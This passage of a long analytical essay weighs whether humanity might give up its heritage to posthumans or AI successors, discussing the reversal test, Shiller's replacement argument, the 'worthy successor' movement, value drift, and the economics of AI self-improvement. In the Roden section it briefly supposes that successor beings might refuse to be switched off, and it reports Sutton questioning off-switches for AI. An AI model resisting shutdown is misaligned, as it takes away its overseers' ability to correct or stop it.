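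People's values already differ widely, yet most people probably wouldn't call a future run by another culture worthless. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because people in every culture get bored. Cultural differences are small variations within a shared human nature, whereas an artificial mind might lack something that every culture takes for granted.

Yudkowsky does not want people to stay as they are forever. He thinks they need a standard for telling an improvement from a random change, and that the only one they have comes from human values. Successors could revise those values a great deal if they did it for reasons that human values support.

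### Becoming posthuman by present standards

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2009), Bostrom defends becoming posthuman by appealing to three capacities people already value: staying healthy, thinking well, and feeling and responding appropriately. A woman who recovers her hearing is glad to follow her friends' conversation again, and she would probably also be glad of a further treatment that let her hear harmonies she had always missed. Bostrom sees no reason why such gains should stop being good at the highest level any human has reached. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and accepts that others could be terrible.

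Elsewhere he answers the objection that nobody can value a life they cannot imagine. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that something is a value for people if they would want it once fully acquainted with it. A five-year-old may find love stories dull, but the child already has the makings of an adult who will care about love. People today might likewise already value posthuman experiences that no human brain can have.

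Getting acquainted with such a life, however, might require a new brain. If the woman came to love posthuman music only after engineers had redesigned her hearing and her tastes, her approval might reflect values she already had or values they had given her. L. A. Paul's future vampires face the same problem. Bostrom's argument is more convincing for changes that extend what someone already enjoys than for changes that also replace the way she judges them.

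### The reversal test

People often reject an enhancement without being able to say what is wrong with it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many of them simply prefer whatever they are used to. They take as their example a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Their test has three steps:

1. Someone objects that raising everyone's intelligence would have bad results overall.
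2. Ask them about lowering everyone's intelligence instead. They will almost certainly say that this would be bad too.
3. They now seem to believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because evolution was not aiming for the best level, so they need to give a reason.

In a passage reprinted on the web page *Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord concede that objectors can often give a reason, such as that the treatment is risky or that schools and workplaces would take decades to adjust. But as Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) explains, people are poor judges of risk and tend to exaggerate the downsides of change. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test, in which keeping things as they are also requires a change.

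Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will slowly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, so doctors give everyone a treatment that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Hardly anyone would object. Years later the chemical breaks down, and the treatment will now make people cleverer than they have ever been unless they have another procedure to lower their intelligence. Someone who opposes raising human intelligence but would refuse that procedure accepts the higher level after all, and must explain why she would not have let people reach it directly.

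Cohen's view is the natural answer to the first test. Someone who values humans as the particular creatures they are can reject a change in either direction without claiming the present level is ideal, just as a man can want his wife to be neither taller nor shorter. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational for this kind of reason.

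The second test is harder for Cohen. If people should keep human minds as they are, they have at least some reason to accept the procedure that would make them less intelligent, which seems absurd. He could reply that a modest rise in intelligence would not change what human beings are, any more than electric light changed All Souls. But then he would have no objection to the original treatment either.

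The tests are of little use for judging losses that have no opposite. Intelligence can go up or down, but exchanging the grandmother's songs for some unknown art has no reverse. A person can want to keep the songs without believing they are the best possible. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

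Hanson made a broader accusation of bias in 2023, arguing that most fear of AI is fear of the future. People worry that AI systems will become more powerful than humans, hold different values and push them aside, but given enough time, their human descendants would probably do the same. Medieval peasants might have been horrified by today's values. He thinks someone who accepts that their great-grandchildren will live by their own values should be more tolerant of artificial descendants.

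The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If a far future full of alien values would be bad, the fear should extend to human descendants, who could also bring it about. Human children also inherit safeguards that AI systems may lack. A body, a need for company and most of Brown's universals limit how far their values can drift in one lifetime. Hanson is right that unfamiliarity alone doesn't prove a future would be bad, but people who fear losing what they value are objecting to something more specific than unfamiliarity.

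### Handing over to better minds

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the Earth to artificial successors. He assumed that people would be able to create artificial minds with every morally important feature of human ones, including consciousness, love and creativity, and would find it fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and other human failings.

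Shiller's moral argument starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even though a different policy would lead to different people being born. He argues that if people must avoid making the future much worse for a small benefit, they should also make it much better when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice. He concludes that if the land and energy that support human beings could support artificial beings with far better lives, people should use those resources for artificial children instead of human ones.

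Shiller opposes using force and does not ask anyone to die. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. Anyone who wanted human children could still have them. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing", but leaves open whether it would be a duty.

Shiller answers three objections to replacing humanity with artificial beings. Some people think that struggle and failure give human lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them, and that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will later appreciate being solvent. Others would rather improve human beings, but he thinks starting from scratch would be easier, and human bodies would still need food and farmland. Still others value humanity as part of the world's diversity.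 He replies that artificial beings could be far more diverse, and that a few small human communities could remain.

Shiller's argument is weakest in what it counts as a sacrifice. His principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and he thinks this one is small because nobody has to suffer. Cohen would count the end of humanity as a great loss in itself, even if the last people died happy. Shiller suspects that this attachment to humanity resembles a bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Williams denied this, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Williams. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher defends a milder proposal, which gives humanity no reason to disappear. He thinks that creating artificial offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after present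 people die.

A small movement now wants something closer to Shiller's conclusion. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, who researches the AI market, held a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor", an AI so much better than humans that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and create forms of value they cannot imagine. One AI researcher at the event was content for humans to die out because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI systems, which had learned from human writing.

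Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has expressed similar views. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an interview in which he compared AI systems to children and asked whether parents would want a button to switch a child off for misbehaving. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that people should not resist the succession even if it might "displace us from existence". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes a critic, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who told the Wall Street Journal that few people believe this but that those who do hold very influential positions.

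Sutton's comparison leaves out much of what makes parents willing to step aside. Their children resemble them, usually love them, and do not normally kill them for their property. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel also objects to Faggella's cosmic perspective, writing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves. But she does not want to preserve the species unchanged, because "human" has never been a fixed category.

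Alexander could accept successors if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He would not call it a catastrophe if cyborgs and robots settled the galaxy, argued about politics and remembered humanity fondly. But he can also imagine an unconscious system turning the galaxy into paperclips, and he doesn't expect acceptable successors to appear by default. Since Faggella has no use for a torch that doesn't carry the flame, he should agree at least that successors must be conscious.

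### Is the disagreement about facts or values?

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) contains a formula that helps to separate the two. An agent following it multiplies each being's wellbeing by that being's connectedness to the agent, then adds up the results. Connectedness is how much of the agent's distinctive pattern the being carries. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would give every conscious being the same weight. The table applies both approaches to four possible futures, using invented numbers.

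| Who inherits the future | Wellbeing | Connectedness | Weighted score | Score with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human beings | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Conscious AI that keeps up human friendships and songs | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Conscious AI with no interest in anything human | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Unconscious AI trained on all human writing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a successor is conscious is a question of fact, and the answer could change its wellbeing from 10 to 0. How much connectedness should count is a question of value. With these numbers, a successor twice as happy as humans is preferable if its connectedness is above 0.4. No experiment could show someone that they ought to use these weights and not equal ones. (The two questions are not perfectly separate. Hendrycks leaves open what wellbeing is, and if an unconscious system could have it just by getting what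 it wanted, the last row would no longer be zero.)

Nobody knows how to settle whether artificial minds would be conscious. Hoel supports his doubts with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rule books so well that his written replies seem fluent. Fewer than 18 per cent of philosophers surveyed in 2020 thought that the room understood Chinese. Hoel also helped to develop integrated information theory, which implies that even a perfect emulation of a brain might feel nothing. One of his readers replies that no single neuron understands anything either, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. Shiller thinks it reasonable to doubt that anyone could know whether artificial minds are conscious, but warns critics not to rely on this doubt alone, because better science might remove it.

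If a reliable test showed that a proposed successor was conscious, happy and kind, Faggella and Shiller would be ready to hand over the future, and Alexander might be too if nobody used force. Cohen, Williams and Hoel could accept the result and still think that something irreplaceable would be lost. They disagree with the others about whether a successor's origin matters, and more evidence about the successor would not change that.

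### Judging posthumans before they exist

Even a reliable test for consciousness might not show whether posthuman lives were good. Roden notes that most ethical thinking concerns beings who have a self and whose lives can go well or badly. A swarm of linked processors might have experiences without any sense of being someone. The test would then show that the swarm was conscious, but not whether its existence was worth having.

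Roden describes a problem he calls the posthuman impasse. People whose technology might lead to posthumans ought to work out whether this would be good, because so much is at stake. But if posthumans differ from humans as much as humans differ from other primates, people may be unable to judge them fairly.

His solution depends on his claim that nobody can predict a disconnection but people may be able to understand one afterwards. If people ought to evaluate posthumans and can do so only once posthumans exist, then people have an interest in creating them. If only an altered mind could understand posthumans, some people may also have an interest in becoming posthuman.

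The obvious objection is the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone whose activity might cause great harm. Nobody can prove in advance that a disconnection will be safe, so the principle seems to forbid it. Roden replies that a rule against every action with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology, since people who depend on it might suffer badly. A more sensible rule would require some evidence of danger before people took precautions. But on his account, that evidence will appear only when a technology is nearly able to cause a disconnection. People must get that close to see it, so he concludes that reasonable caution is compatible with trying to create posthumans.

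This conclusion goes further than the argument allows. People would have to approach a disconnection to see the evidence, but they would not have to go through with it. Virologists' interest in knowing how deadly a new virus is gives them a reason to study it in a sealed laboratory, not to release it. Moreover, the duty to evaluate posthumans exists only because people might create them. If everyone could reliably agree not to, they would have much less need to know what posthuman lives would be like.

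People also could not use what they learned to reverse the first disconnection. By definition, the new beings could live and reproduce without human help, and they might refuse to be switched off. Roden is right that observing one disconnection could help people predict similar ones later, but this would be useful only if the first one left humans with enough power to act on what they learned.

Caution has a weakness too, because people who refuse to go near the technology may leave the decision to others who are less careful. A compromise would be to study altered minds while they still depended on the human network. An upload running on a computer that people maintained could describe its experiences, show whether it still cared about its daughter, and let an earlier copy of itself question it. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the upload might behave differently once it no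 longer needed anyone, but people could learn a good deal while they were still able to stop.

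## How likely is it?

No society has merged with machines or handed its future to artificial successors, so the nearest evidence comes from smaller changes. Farming, roads, schools and industry have altered what people inherit, and researchers have measured some of the losses.

### What survived earlier upheavals

Languages are easier to count than songs or feast days. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) examined 6,511 spoken languages, over 90 per cent of the world's total. They classed 37 per cent as endangered, meaning that these languages were at least losing first-language speakers. About 5 per cent of all the languages studied, or 13 per cent of the endangered ones, had no first-language speakers left. Without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and more than 1,500 languages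 could disappear by 2100.

*The network nature of language endangerment hotspots* (Lee, Siew and Ng, 2022) used a longer list, of 3,423 languages at some level of risk, nearly half of the roughly 7,000 that linguists have documented. Critically endangered languages tended to have neighbours in similar danger, so losses tend to cluster.

Bromham and colleagues also tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment. Languages that bordered many others were safer on average, so contact between neighbouring peoples did not seem to be a threat. Languages were in more danger where there were more roads and where people spent more years at school. Roads may draw people to towns where the work is in another language, and schools often teach only in a national one. The statistical model explains just 34 per cent of the variation, and it cannot fully account for past massacres or governments that punished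 people for speaking their own language. Even so, the pattern resembles the invented family's story, since parents who get the road and school they want may have grandchildren who no longer understand the old songs.

Values can also change a great deal within one lifetime, but they have not been converging worldwide. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions between 1981 and 2022, and found that national averages moved further apart on 27 of them. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent in the first survey to 18 per cent in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Countries in the same region, however, became more alike. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, the gap stopped widening after the fifth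 of the seven survey rounds.

Support for one value therefore fell by more than half among Australians in about forty years, without implants. But support for the same value rose among Pakistanis. If such divergence is typical, a worldwide loss would require something that pushed most countries in the same direction at once.

Much of humanity's heritage has also lasted. Most of Brown's human universals, such as mourning, music and a preference for one's own children, survived the rise of farming, cities and industry. Some organised traditions have lasted for centuries, and the Hutterites are still growing although many members leave. Other traditions were ended by force. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had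 disappeared from Europe. Lists of long-lived traditions also make traditions look more durable than they are, because many that died out left no record.

All these changes happened to people with much the same kind of brain. Tomasik suggests in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that this is partly why universals are so stable. A girl whose grandparents gave up their language can still learn it from recordings, and a song of mourning will still make sense to her because she can grieve. If an implant had removed her ability to grieve, the recording would not restore it. The historical record is therefore good evidence that people give up parts of their culture under ordinary pressures, but usually keep their deepest attachments when their brains stay the same. It cannot be used to estimate the rate of loss for people whose brains have changed. It is a better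 guide to a future in which unaltered people leave decisions to AI, although it is no evidence of what the AI systems would value.

### Is radical change the default?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the long-run future, thinks people should expect their distant descendants to be radically different from them. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that can do science. It notices that tails have been getting longer since the dinosaurs died out (a trend Tomasik made up) and predicts that this will continue forever. People who expect the growth of compassion over the past few centuries to continue indefinitely may be making the same mistake. Tomasik expects posthuman values to differ from present ones as much as present ones differ from that mammal's, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims otherwise.

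He supports this with a version of the Copernican principle, which says that observers should not assume they occupy a special place. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, so it would be very surprising if the humans of this century were the ones whose values lasted for billions more. Someone who believes she is the cleverest person alive is almost certainly wrong, and people who think their values will last forever may be wrong for the same reason.

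But this argument treats every form of life as an equal candidate. No earlier mammal could write down what it cared about, let alone build a machine to enforce it, which is evidence that our position is unusual. If technology makes it possible to stabilise values, the fair comparison is with the generations that have this technology, and people alive today may be among the first. The argument still has some force within that smaller group. If a hundred generations were equally likely to be the one that fixed its values for good, the first would have a one in a hundred chance.

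Tomasik accepts that values might eventually stop drifting, comparing them to a golf ball that rolls around until it happens to fall into a hole. The AI-run institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be one such hole. But he also thinks AGI might first make values change faster, partly because programmers can rewrite a computer's goals much more quickly than evolution alters brains.

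An AI system that improves itself must also keep its goals through every revision. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a system which cannot prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong eventually, because each change carries a risk. If a system revises itself a billion times, and each revision has a one in a billion chance of altering its goals, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the goals will stay the same. If the risk per revision is one in a million, the chance is practically zero. Proofs would solve the problem, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could supply them for systems that learn their behaviour and that even their makers cannot interpret. Having older copies check each revision would reduce the risk but not remove it.

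He considers goal preservation difficult, though perhaps possible. If it does come, he thinks values may have drifted so far by then that the ones preserved would seem almost completely alien to people today.

The weakness of this argument is its timescale. Over 50 million years, ordinary evolution would probably change people beyond recognition even without technology. A loss counts as abandoning the heritage only if it is greater than what ordinary history produces. Tomasik gives good reason to expect that present values will not last a million years by default, but his argument is much weaker evidence about the next three centuries.

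### Would fixed values keep their influence?

Robin Hanson also doubts that people can stop values from drifting any time soon. In 2018, he called value drift "one of those possibly lamentable facts of life that we cannot change", at least for now. He thought engineers might be able to build AI systems whose values drifted much less than people's do, by keeping those values in a small, well-protected part of the program, with spare copies. But the world's overall mix of values would still change, because some systems would gain influence and others lose it.

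The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2014 that the mix of values might become more stable. At present, a rich woman has to pay employees and leave her money to children, who have their own values. If machines did the work and shared her values, her wealth could go on serving those values indefinitely. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the world's resources could then expect to keep that share as the economy grew.

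Tomasik replies that shares would vary widely in practice, because some owners would invest in the next Google and others in the next Pets.com. Wars do not destroy property at random, because people with similar values tend to live in the same places. A coalition could also take a minority's wealth at any time. Christiano agrees that shares would stay constant only on average.

Most traditions can lose much of their share of the world's wealth even if the average share stays the same. Suppose that in each generation, a small tradition's share is equally likely to rise or fall by half. Its expected share never changes, but after five good generations and five bad ones, it has only 24 per cent of the share it started with (1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 0.24). A few lucky traditions keep the average up while most decline. People could therefore keep their values unchanged and still lose nearly all their influence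 over the future.

### Bostrom's four families of futures

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) groups the possible long-run futures into four families. The human heritage could have a different fate in each.

| Family | What happens | What could become of the heritage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Humans die out and leave no successors | All of it ends, though nobody abandoned it |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers | Much of the culture is lost each time, but human nature remains |
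| Plateau | Technology stops advancing before it transforms human life | Culture and values keep changing as before, or a stable regime freezes them |
| Posthumanity | Technology fundamentally changes the human condition | It may survive, or something unknown may replace it |

The outcome people fear belongs mainly to the last family, posthumanity. But a society can be posthuman, as Bostrom defines it here, without losing its heritage. It needs only one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or almost complete control over what most people see and hear. If the fishing town's residents lived to 600 and still kept every feast day, they would meet this definition. The probability of posthumanity is therefore roughly an upper limit on the probability of the feared outcome.

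Bostrom argues that the two middle families become less likely the further ahead one looks. A pattern of collapse and recovery can continue only if every cycle avoids both extinction and a breakthrough to posthumanity. If each cycle had a 5 per cent chance of ending in one or the other, the chance of the pattern lasting a hundred cycles would be less than 1 per cent.

A permanent plateau would need some explanation. The laws of physics do not seem to rule out a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would only delay it, as long as researchers could solve the problems one at a time. People might choose to stop, but everyone would have to comply, including secret laboratories, for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing that might take surveillance or control over people's motives so thorough that it would itself transform the human condition. Bostrom considers a plateau slightly more likely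 than endless collapse, because a very stable government might maintain one. In his shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, he says that if humanity avoids catastrophe, it would be "myopic" to assume that technology will never transform human nature.

This leaves extinction and posthumanity as the likely long-run futures, but doesn't show how likely each is. But MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation within the next few hundred million years. It would inherit from humanity only what it dug up.

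The argument also doesn't show that posthumans would give up their heritage. Bostrom thinks that if research continues, people will probably acquire nearly every important capability that technology can provide, but he stresses that having a capability does not mean using it. People might know for ten thousand years how to edit their children's affections and hardly ever do it. We would need another reason to expect them to do it, such as competition or a long series of small, attractive steps.

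### Is a singularity necessary?

Bostrom describes how humanity could reach a posthuman condition gradually or suddenly. Only the sudden change would be a singularity, but people could lose their heritage without one, as in Bernal's scheme.

A sudden change would leave regulators, courts and elections, which already move slowly, even further behind. A slow change is dangerous for a different reason. People may accept a harmful change that comes in small steps, hidden among ordinary ups and downs, when they would have fought it if it had come all at once. The geographer Jared Diamond calls this "creeping normalcy". If the fishing town changed completely in thirty years, the woman who sang the songs might still be alive to object, but if the change took three hundred years, nobody would remember what the town had been like.

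Bostrom has several doubts about Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. Exponential trends may not continue, and Kurzweil chose fields that were growing unusually fast. The world economy, which reflects every useful invention, has taken about twenty years to double. The historian Vaclav Smil argues that the 1880s were the most inventive decade so far.

A more general objection to any intelligence explosion is that researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. Smarter machines would help, but an explosion would happen only if their intelligence grew faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

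### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Researchers can now roughly test that condition with data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without companies adding more researchers, training computers or other outside resources. It shows that even fully automated research might not cause the explosion Good predicted, because new ideas could become harder to find or some other input could run short.

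Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while the resources devoted to research have also roughly tripled, so this is about 1.
2. **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort when AI capabilities improve, and there is almost no direct evidence about its size.
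3. **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** Past models suggest a value of about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. With the first and third values fixed, the second must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

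To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

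At 9 per cent, the product of the three quantities is about 0.6. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would eventually cause a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent, then one of less than 0.4 per cent, and so on until the effect faded away. AI would speed up research without causing an explosion.

The true figure may be below 9 per cent, because engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may contribute much more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

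Other evidence points towards a slowdown. Finding better algorithms may require larger experiments, and companies could run short of chips, electricity, money or good data. AI systems that optimise code may soon use up the easy gains. Public opposition could also slow progress. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

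Cunningham and colleagues also expect any acceleration to begin in narrow fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress there might not carry over to work that is harder to check. An AI system brilliant at writing code might still be unable to run the fishing town's council or work out how to add a memory to a brain. Most of the ways people could lose their heritage depend on these broader abilities. A narrow acceleration might still produce those abilities, for example if the system discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

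### What the published estimates measure

MacAskill's estimate is the most relevant to lock-in. He expects events before 2100 to settle about a third of today's uncertainty about the value of the future. He measures that uncertainty as variance, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread.

Suppose the long-run future will be either excellent or worthless, and the chances are now equal. If the variance fell by a third, people in 2100 would be about 79 per cent sure which outcome to expect. That is a large change for one century, but it could be towards either outcome. The one-third reduction also includes the effects of extinction and AI takeover, though MacAskill attributes most of it to other causes.

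Other published figures concern a single step towards the feared outcome, or a different disaster altogether.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MacAskill | About a third | Expected fall this century in the variance of the future's value |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, as MacAskill reported in 2025 | 77 per cent by 2045, 90 per cent by 2100 | AGI arrives, on one definition |
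| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in May 2026 | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 | An AI system exists that could build its own successor without help |
| Experts and experienced forecasters, in 2025 | 20 per cent and 8 per cent by 2029 | The growth rate of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, triples |
| The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey | 50 per cent by 2125 | Someone emulates a human brain |
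| John Leslie, a philosopher | 30 per cent within five centuries | Humanity fails to survive |
| Martin Rees, an astronomer | At least 50 per cent this century | Humanity fails to survive |
| Bostrom | At least 25 per cent | Humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential |

None of these is an estimate of the chance that humanity will abandon its heritage. Bernal came closest in 1929, when he guessed that his own scheme had about an even chance.

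The figures also cannot simply be combined. Clark's forecast is about what an AI system could do, while the experts' forecast is about how fast resources and algorithms will improve, so they could both be right. Bostrom's figure has no time limit in his longer essay, but his shorter one applies it to this century. He also warns that people who think the dangers are serious are more likely to write books about them, which may make the published estimates of extinction risk too high.

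### How to build an estimate

Anyone who wants a figure for the outcome itself has to construct one. The numbers below are invented and only show the method.

Merging could lead humanity to lose its heritage in three steps. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the technology works and spreads widely. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that it greatly changes what people care about. If that happens, there is a 0.5 chance that nobody reverses it. The probability of all three steps is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

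Suppose competition among uploads has a 0.15 chance of leading to the same result, and handing decisions to AI has a 0.2 chance. Adding the three figures gives 0.45, but this counts some futures more than once, because more than one route could lead to the result in the same future. If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to it is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 0.61. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 0.39.

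The routes are probably not independent, since rapid progress in AI would make all of them easier. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each route is twice as likely to succeed as in the first calculation, with chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If it is slow, none of them succeeds. Each route's overall probability is unchanged, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.33, because the successes now tend to occur in the same futures. If the two less likely routes could succeed only when the most likely one did, that chance would be 0.2.

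One route could also make another less likely. People who left everything to AI early on might never bother to merge with it. If each route ruled out the others, the total probability would be the full 0.45.

The steps within a route also depend on one another, because people whose values had changed might not want to change them back. If the chance that nobody reverses the change were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the probability of the merging route would rise from 0.1 to 0.16.

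These totals all assume that humanity survives long enough for the routes to matter. If there were a 30 per cent chance of extinction first, which is Leslie's figure for the next five centuries, the total of 0.39 would fall to 0.27, though this would not comfort those who fear losing humanity's heritage.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to lower the figure for AI. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so natural selection gave them drives to survive and compete. Language models do not have to maintain themselves, and they produce answers to serve people's purposes. Heylighen concludes that they have no motive to dominate anyone, and that they absorb human values along with knowledge from their training texts.

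If Heylighen is right, AI successors built on language models would be less alien than many people fear. But the estimated probability should not fall to zero, because people could still lose their influence to obedient systems. His theory also suggests an exception for feral AI systems, which would face the same kind of selection that gave animals their drives.

Small disagreements about the inputs change the result a lot. Raising each of the three steps in the merging route by 0.1 would increase its probability from 0.1 to 0.18. The result also depends on how people divide up the problem. A sceptic might split the same route into six steps, give each a generous 0.7 and get 0.12. A pessimist could add a fourth independent route with a 0.1 chance, raising the total from 0.39 to 0.45.

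An estimate also needs a time frame. If the chance of losing the heritage were a constant 5 per cent per century, it would be 40 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99 per cent over ten thousand. Two people could therefore assume the same rate even if one considers the loss unlikely in her grandchildren's lifetime and the other considers it almost certain eventually.
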